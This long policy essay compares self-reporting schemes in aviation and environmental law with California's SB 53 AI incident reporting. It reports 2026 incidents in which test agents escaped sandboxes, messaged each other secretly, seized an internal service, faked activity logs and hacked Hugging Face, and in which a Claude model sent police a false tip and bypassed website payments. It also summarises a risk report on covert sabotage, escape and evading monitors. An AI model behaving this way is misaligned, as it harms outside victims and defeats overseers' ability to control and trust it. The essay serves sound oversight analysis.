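Suppose a regulator finds a hidden violation with probability 0.1 and fines the firm 100. Hiding the violation costs 10 on average, so a firm that cares only about money should confess if the fine for confessing is 9. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) identifies two advantages of such a scheme. Firms that confess face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger one, and the regulator does not have to catch them. For example, a regulator that inspects a tenth of 1,000 factories makes 100 visits. If 200 factories confess, it can inspect the other 800 at the same rate with only 80 visits. The scheme also deters violations nearly as well as before, because a violation now costs the firm 9 instead of an average of 10.

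If the chance of discovery falls to 0.01, a firm that hides a violation pays only 1 on average, so it has no financial reason to confess and pay 9. To make confessing worthwhile, the regulator would have to either cut the fine for confessing to less than 1, in which case breaking the rule would still cost almost nothing, or raise the fine for hiding to more than 900.

California's maximum fine is $1 million, so if a false internal-use summary had a 1% chance of being discovered, the expected fine would be at most $10,000.

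This simple version assumes that firms already know what they have done wrong. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) point out in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that firms often have to look for violations first, which can be expensive. Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at its Texas facilities. Looking is also risky, because an employee may leak the results or a court may demand them.

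Suppose the fine for a violation is 100, and looking for violations raises the chance that the regulator learns of one from 0.1 to 0.3. A firm that has looked and found a violation expects a fine of 30 if it stays silent, so it would confess if the fine for confessing were 20. But a firm that foresees this won't look, because the expected fine for a violation it never finds is only 10. The fine for confessing therefore has to be below 10 to make looking worthwhile. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to search its agents' logs for attempts to evade monitoring.

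### NASA's reports from pilots

In October 1974 United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but only people inside United heard about it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in May 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because it recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

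Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers send in most of the reports, though FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites anyone to do so. They describe hazards as well as their own mistakes. In return, the FAA will not fine a person who reports a violation or suspend their licence, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the conditions:

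- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may not know whether anyone at the FAA noticed. Filing a report takes little time and could save the pilot's licence, so it makes sense even if the chance of discovery is small. The system excludes deliberate violations, so pilots cannot break a rule on purpose and avoid the penalty by reporting it.

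Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter for more detail. NASA sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name and the date as proof of filing. It then removes the identifying details and destroys the original. Reports that the analysts select for closer study go into a public database without names, so airlines and researchers can learn from them.

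NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area of pavement for one in use. Another alert led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA picked these examples to show the system working, but they are the kind of small, specific problem a regulator might otherwise miss.

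### Why report counts are not accident rates

By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023.

That increase does not show that flying became more dangerous. If aviation workers report a tenth of 1,000 incidents one year and a fifth of 800 the next, reports rise from 100 to 160 even though there were fewer incidents. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but this drop is very weak evidence of how safe each flight was. Several people may also report the same event, though NASA's analysts combine those reports in the database.

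People nevertheless often treat the reports as statistically valid data, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article. It adds that airlines' automatic monitoring of flight data may change what crews choose to report. A count of voluntary reports from AI companies' staff would have the same weakness. If one company's staff filed ten times as many reports as another's, the company might have worse models, or its staff might be more willing to speak up.

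Nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the system prevents. In 2004, US government auditors noted that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating it (cited in a footnote in Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, 2008). In 2025, the government was still asking pilots how effective they thought it was. The evidence for the system is that its users like it and that it has revealed hazards, which is decent evidence but much weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment.

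A reporter's identity would also be harder to hide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar planes on similar routes, so a report without names could have come from any of them. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a detailed account of how an agent got around a particular monitoring system would probably reveal the company, and perhaps the team.

### Southwest Airlines

The FAA runs a separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program for airlines. A company that reports its own violation directly to the FAA and fixes the cause can avoid a penalty.

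In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007 Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 planes, and it told an FAA inspector the next day. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the inspector should have made sure Southwest grounded the planes. Instead he encouraged the airline to make a formal disclosure, which would protect it from a fine.

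The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest stated that it was now complying, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected plane, but it had not done so. In the eight days after Southwest first told the inspector about the problem, the affected planes made 1,451 flights carrying about 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the planes, it found cracks in five.

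Before Southwest's disclosure, the planes had flown for months without the inspections and made more than 60,000 flights in violation of FAA directives, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The disclosure revealed the problem and probably shortened it. But the FAA had the authority to stop the flights at once, and its inspector let them continue.

The inspector could do this because the programme let one person both accept a disclosure and close the case, without requiring his manager's review. The Southwest employee who handled the airline's disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had reported to him and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency.

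The FAA was also supposed to check that Southwest had fixed the underlying problem before waiving a penalty, but it repeatedly accepted fixes that failed. Between December 2006 and the Inspector General's report in June 2008, Southwest violated four safety directives a total of eight times.

The FAA was also unlikely to find such violations on its own. It had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety directives since 1999, and when Southwest made its disclosure, FAA inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections in at least five years. One of the two FAA inspectors who blew the whistle had raised concerns as early as 2003. After he objected to the handling of the 2007 disclosure, someone made an anonymous complaint against him, and the FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated the complaint, which it never substantiated. The inspector who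 had let the planes fly admitted doing so, and the FAA moved him to another office.

The FAA proposed a record fine of $10.2 million in March 2008, about a year after the disclosure and a month after Congress had asked for an investigation. Southwest called the fine unfair and said it had consulted the FAA and thought it was following the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reports that the airline's chairman and chief executive conceded the next month that "better judgment should have been exercised".

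One bad case cannot show how often disclosure programmes fail, because an airline that reports a fault and fixes it rarely makes the news. The FAA argued that such programmes reveal problems it could not otherwise find. The Inspector General recommended that a second official approve each disclosure and that inspectors verify the fixes, but did not propose ending the programme. He also wanted the FAA to move supervisory inspectors between airlines periodically, but the FAA refused.

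Twelve years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) again criticised the FAA's oversight of Southwest. By then the airline had carried 17.2 million passengers on planes that had not properly gone through safety checks, according to Fronteras Desk's *FAA Inspector General Issues Report Critical Of FAA, Southwest Airlines*.

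### The EPA's discount for confessing

Since 1995 the EPA's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own environmental violations. An EPA fine can have two parts, one based on the gravity of the violation and one that recovers what the company gained from it. A company that finds a violation through systematic audits pays nothing for gravity, while one that finds it another way gets 75% off that part. If the gravity part were $100,000 and the gain were $40,000, a company that found the violation through systematic audits would owe $40,000, and one that found it another way would owe $65,000. However, the EPA has tried to recover the gain in less than 1% of more than 10,500 disclosures, according to *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

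To qualify, the company must report the violation within 21 days of discovering it, normally correct it within 60 days, and take steps to stop it happening again. The policy excludes repeated violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations the company found through monitoring that the law already required.

These disclosures are less secret than California's summaries, since researchers have obtained records of them through freedom of information requests.

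### What companies confess

According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organisations have disclosed violations to the EPA at nearly 28,000 facilities, and 55.3% of the violations were of the right-to-know act that created the Toxics Release Inventory. At least in the early years, few of the disclosures concerned pollution itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA had found itself. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations, but only 17.0% of the ones the EPA found. In one newsletter the EPA highlighted 600 disclosed violations, of which 511 came from GTE, a telephone company that had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

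The 91.5% figure depends heavily on a few companies, since three of the 137 cases accounted for 1,493 of the violations. But the EPA's proposed fines, before any discount, also suggest that the disclosed violations were less serious.

The cost of correcting a violation may explain much of this pattern. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.1, the fine for a hidden violation is 100, and the EPA forgives the whole fine if the company confesses. Filing a missing form costs 1. If the company hides the omission, it expects to pay 0.1 × (100 + 1), or about 10, so it confesses. Controlling an illegal emission might cost 50. If the company hides the emission, it expects to pay 0.1 × (100 + 50), or 15, which is less than the 50 it would pay after confessing, so it stays silent. It would confess only if the fine for hiding the emission were more than 450.

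AI developers would probably make similar choices. A developer would lose almost nothing by reporting that it submitted a summary late, but reporting that its best model evades monitoring might force it to stop using the model for research, which could cost it far more than any fine in California's law.

### Who confesses

*Turning Themselves In*, an early version of Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more. State laws that granted immunity to companies that disclosed violations may have increased disclosure, but laws that kept companies' internal audits out of court had no detectable effect. These results fit the theory that firms report themselves because they expect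 the regulator to catch them.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement encouraged disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that did not, but the authorities had caught the companies in the second group breaking the law. Many of those companies had presumably been inspected too, which would make it hard to see any effect of inspections on the first group. Short and Toffel's result therefore seems more reliable on this point.

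The EPA's threat of enforcement has since weakened. The agency filed 16 civil lawsuits in 2025, compared with 67 in 2021, 86 in 2017 and 127 in 2013, each the first year of a presidential term, according to the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a campaign group. It is also relying more on voluntary disclosure, according to *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025), which is written for companies. Lawsuits are only part of enforcement, because the EPA also imposes penalties without going to court and states do many inspections themselves. But if the chance of discovery has fallen as well, companies now have less reason to disclose anything expensive to fix.

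### Whether confessing leads to better conduct

Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not but were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years. Among those that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, they counted releases caused by abnormal events such as ruptured tanks. After a facility disclosed, its abnormal releases fell by 20% relative to those of facilities that had not disclosed, or by about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7.

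The improvement came from facilities that already had clean records, where such releases fell by 23%. At facilities with recent violations they fell by 7%, which could easily have been chance. Among facilities that disclosed, regulators cut inspections by 23% at those with clean records but not at those with poor ones. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, though some EPA staff told the researchers that a disclosure made them suspect a company of hiding other problems.

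There are two reasons to be careful with the 20% figure. Disclosing may not have caused the improvement, since a new manager who takes safety seriously might both disclose old violations and repair the tanks. The facilities also reported these releases themselves, and those inspected less often had less reason to worry about omitting one. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that the disclosing firms also improved their compliance with the law. According to *Virtue or Else* in Stanford Social Innovation Review, a later study by the same researchers found that firms kept their promises to police themselves only under certain conditions, and that continued monitoring by regulators mattered more than threats.

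The difference between good and bad performers is the most worrying part of this evidence for AI, because a confidential regime might help a careful developer become more careful without changing the behavior of the developer most likely to cause a disaster.

### What California's confidential reports would need

In 2015 the EPA said that the number of disclosures it received had strained its ability to resolve them, and it introduced an online portal that processes routine ones automatically. For more complicated disclosures, the portal sends an acknowledgement, and the agency screens them for crimes and imminent hazards. The EPA decides whether the company qualifies for a penalty discount only if it later considers enforcement.

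California will receive far fewer reports, so its officials could read every one, but they would need expertise to use them. NASA's staff have more than 600 years of combined aviation experience, and the organisations they alert can usually check a faulty chart or a confusing sign themselves. A summary of the risk from an unreleased AI model is much harder to check, especially without the tests it is based on.

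Those who report truthfully also need protection. A developer that discovers an error in an old summary will be slower to correct it if the correction is likely to bring a fine. But the protection should have conditions, as NASA's does, and should end if the developer keeps running a faulty system. Employees need their own protection, since it took whistleblowers to reveal how the FAA had handled Southwest's disclosure.

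A higher chance of discovery would help, but probably not enough by itself. If audits or whistleblowers raised the chance of exposing a false summary from 1% to 20%, the largest expected fine would rise from $10,000 to $200,000, which is 0.04% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file a summary. Confidentiality also removes much of the embarrassment that might otherwise make up for a small fine, unless the state publishes its findings when a company has misled it.

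Officials who accept reports without checking them could make matters worse. If a developer described a dangerous practice in a summary and heard nothing back, it could later say that the state had known about the practice and had not objected. Southwest made a similar claim when the FAA finally tried to fine it.

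## The 2026 incidents with unreleased AI models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did, and California officials later said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI each later disclosed other events that the law probably did not require them to report either. Where the timeline is known, most of the delay came before the developer understood what its models had done, and a reporting duty could have shortened that part only indirectly.

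### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated system, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

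The warning signs began almost two months earlier:

- 26 May: By this date, agents in training have gained internet access they should not have. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared system.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop.
- 5 July: After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. They take it offline, and the tests resume on 7 July.
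- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data.
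- 19 July: An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI publishes its first statement.

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but not which model the system used. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions. The agents took some private data and login details, but the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

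OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it probably could not have kept it secret, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI system while investigating. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if its victim had noticed nothing.

Most of the dates before 16 July come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page review on 26 August, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. The same article gives the review period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) gives a start date of 7 July. Both periods exclude May, when staff first saw signs of trouble.

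The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the messages and 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, which matters under California's law.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it had seen someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions".

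The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police centre that checks tips. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and shut down the automated process. The company told the police on 7 October, met them the next day and published its report on 9 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

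| | Attack on Hugging Face | Tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 July |
| Developer detects it | 19 July; links it to Hugging Face on 20 July | 28 September |
| Developer tells those affected | 20 July | 7 October |
| An authority first hears | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | By 7 October, from Anthropic |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 October |

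The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days. The remaining nine are harder to excuse, because Anthropic had found the tip and could easily have contacted the police.

The police, unlike Hugging Face, had noticed nothing, so Anthropic might never have had to admit what happened. Its admission is better evidence for voluntary disclosure than OpenAI's statement in July.

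The same report described Claude exploiting basic coding flaws on websites and getting around payment requirements. Some of the sites belonged to the White House and other government agencies. Anthropic said the incidents "had minimal real-world impact" and that in most of them Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

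Customers could already use Haiku 4.5, so the tip came from internal use of a released model. A disclosure rule limited to unreleased models would not have covered it.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The company resumed both on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These dates do not show when the model gained access, how long staff took to notice, whether the incident affected anyone else, or when any authority heard about it.

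The pause began 25 days after OpenAI published new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. Those safeguards evidently did not prevent another model from getting online. But OpenAI reacted much more strongly than in June, when staff let a test continue after an alert.

### Whether California's law required a report

SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require death or injury, and neither is known to have occurred in any of the three cases. The damage was also far from catastrophic. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

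The Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting this definition, because agents that fake their own logs are deceiving their developer about what they have done. The exception for tests is narrower than KQED's account suggests. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed that evaluation to make models hack the software it gave them, not to make them deceive OpenAI. The secret messages and forbidden internet access had also begun during training, which was not an evaluation.

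The harder condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a billion-dollar cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, and here models had attacked a real company with no human directing them. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". But OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the attack reveals little about the risk from its products, but that argument is weak for internal use, where those protections were missing.

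The state took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell below the threshold. The law's wording could support either answer, and the developer, which has to decide first, has an obvious reason to choose the one that requires no report.

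The tip to Philadelphia is a much clearer case. Claude deceived the police, not Anthropic, and Anthropic had not forbidden it to submit forms. The law may not even cover the model, Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller ones. If its training did not exceed the law's computing threshold, the law only encourages Anthropic to report incidents involving it.

Internet access alone would not have made the September incident reportable either. If the research model had deceived OpenAI to get online, the deception clause might apply, but only if the episode also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

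Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken out to the internet during cybersecurity tests and attacked outside systems. Anthropic said that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. If that is correct, the deception clause in California's law would not apply. Meta disclosed a similar breakout. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

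Authorities heard about the first two cases in other ways. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, and Anthropic told the police about the tip. Neither company is known to have filed a critical safety incident report with California, but such reports are confidential, so outsiders could not easily tell. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

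Even if the attack had qualified, California would have given OpenAI 15 days from discovery to report it. Counting from 19 July, OpenAI could have waited until 3 August, almost two weeks after it told the public.

### Whether an earlier duty to disclose would have helped

A wider reporting duty could have done more, because OpenAI had three warnings before the attack. If the law had required a report whenever a model gained unauthorized internet access or took control of its developer's systems, the deadlines would have depended on which warning counted as discovery.

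| Warning | Report due after 72 hours, as in New York | Report due after 15 days, as in California |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, first alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, second alert | 8 July | 20 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A 15-day deadline would have produced a report before then only for the warning in May, while a 72-hour deadline would have produced reports for all three warnings.

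The best argument for such a duty is that it would have required someone at OpenAI to combine what different teams knew. One team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access in May, but the leaders who handled the alert on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. A legal deadline gives employees a reason to report an odd observation to the legal department, which then has to ask other teams what they know. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response".

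A duty to describe safeguards might also have revealed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An official who knew that OpenAI was testing hacking ability with the filters off could have asked the company why it wasn't monitoring the models' reasoning in those tests.

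Publication also led at least one rival to check its own models. After OpenAI's statement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported. This resembles the benchmarking among factories that Tomar described, except that Anthropic was looking for a fault it had not known about. An auditor who read 300 random runs would have had about a 0.6% chance of finding any of the three incidents, so it mattered that Anthropic knew what to search for and checked every run.

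However, there are good reasons to doubt that a duty to disclose would have prevented the attack. SB 53 was already in force, so OpenAI had to give the state its internal-use summaries. Nobody outside knows what those summaries contained, but they could hardly have described a danger that OpenAI's own leaders had not recognised. In June, OpenAI might have reported that agents had misused an internal service and that staff saw no need to stop the test.

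OpenAI made one disclosure before the attack, on 6 July, when it told the maker of the compromised software about the flaw its agents had found. This was responsible and helped the maker fix the flaw, but it did not lead OpenAI to deal with the models' behaviour. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day, and the agents found another way out.

An official would also have had to understand the warning and be able to act on it. If OpenAI's specialists did not see why the messages between agents mattered, a state employee with a one-page summary probably would not have either. And California's emergency office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

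A reporting duty would have made even less difference in Philadelphia, because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay from 81 days to 75. A public description of the testing programme might have prompted someone to ask whether the model could submit forms on live websites, but Anthropic's own staff, who knew far more about the programme, had not prevented this.

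Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. An audit might have found the unmonitored tests, but only if the auditors had looked in the right place at the right time. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, but if he is right, audits and powers to intervene would probably have mattered more than another report.

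Without a legal duty to disclose, the public depends partly on journalists to learn about incidents. After OpenAI's disclosures in July and August, Reuters linked the company to another incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had not made that incident public. Other developers may have had incidents even if they have disclosed none.

OpenAI says most cheating by its models consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. If a disclosure duty covered every shortcut, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the important ones. A rule limited to models that enter systems without permission would avoid much of this problem. It would have covered the agents' actions in June and July, but not the tip to Philadelphia, which came through a form open to anyone.

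### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test. On 25 July, it also stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It locked away the model's weights. It also paused some training of the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI then required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the monitoring system had rated the 27 June alert severe enough, this rule would have barred the employees who answered it from letting the test continue without showing that the alarm was false. OpenAI also said it was clarifying who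 must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them. After the pause in September, it also removed live internet access from its frontier training and built a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

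Anthropic says it built an automated system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched the records of recent tests of unreleased models for other escapes, and found that models had exploited several mistakes in how staff set up the tests, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere. In October, after finding the tip and the other website incidents, the company turned off live internet access in all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to make it less likely.

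These are substantial changes, and some of them slow research. They came after public embarrassment, and in OpenAI's case after a victim had found the attack, so they are not evidence that a confidential report would have had the same effect. Nearly all the evidence that the companies have carried them out comes from the companies themselves.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

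The November state report that called for wider incident reporting also recommended that companies have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. According to the Governor of California, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. With wider reporting and that power, officials could have learned in early July that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal service, and could have stopped the tests if they had judged the takeover an emergency. OpenAI's staff knew about the takeover, blocked the route the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July.

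## Developers' risk reports and METR's review of Anthropic's

AI developers already publish some of what a mandatory report on internal use might contain. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, rated the risk from misalignment as low and admitted several lapses. METR read a fuller internal version of the report and agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. OpenAI's and Google's accounts cover different subjects, so readers can't easily compare the three companies.

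### What Anthropic published in August 2026

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its 14 August report is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July, so the information was a month old when published. California's law does not require any public document like it.

Anthropic's strongest model in July was Model 2, which the company judged slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5 but weaker in some areas. Anthropic described Model 2 as "heavily used" by its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), but "heavily" is too vague for readers to compare this use with another company's or with Anthropic's own six months later.

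Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment and covers eight ways in which a misaligned model could lead to a catastrophe. These include sabotaging research, escaping, hiding back doors in code to help future models, and continuing to run unnoticed on the company's computers. Anthropic thinks its own use of its models, which outsiders can't see, is more likely to lead to catastrophic harm of this kind than customers' use.

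### The case that the risk was low

Anthropic makes a separate argument for each of three kinds of misalignment. Two of these are "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of tasks, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations.

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
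|---|---|---|
| Known | The misbehaviour seen so far is not catastrophic | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, the absence of observed severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and Anthropic then finds no sign of it. The chance falls to about 0.6% if Anthropic's oversight would expose 95% of such models, but only to about 7% if it would expose 30% of them.

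Anthropic's argument about safeguards on internal use has four steps. A model that set out to do harm would probably try several times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would then act in time. If a model makes *n* independent attempts, a share *m* of them are monitored and the monitor catches a share *d* of those, the chance of catching at least one is

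1 − (1 − *md*)^*n*

With five attempts, 80% of them monitored and half of those caught, the chance of catching at least one is 92%. If the monitor catches only a tenth of the monitored attempts, the chance drops to 34%. The formula also overstates how well the safeguards work, because a trick that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. A model might also wait and make only one attempt.

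Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. It says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The attack on Hugging Face also made Anthropic less confident in part of its argument. When it published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

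### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic also admits things in the report that outsiders would have struggled to discover. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several. Anthropic had run unrestricted, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. It had trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour, and it had let grading during training influence models' written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

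In another lapse, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrass the company that made them, but they don't show that the list is complete. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search for such incidents found three break-ins but missed a set of records. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

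Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company reported on 9 September that it had found nothing else as serious. Less than three weeks later, it discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police. That tip may have fallen outside the search, or Anthropic may have considered it less serious than a break-in. But the fourth case emerged from METR's request for records, not from the company's own first search.

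### METR's review of the misalignment argument

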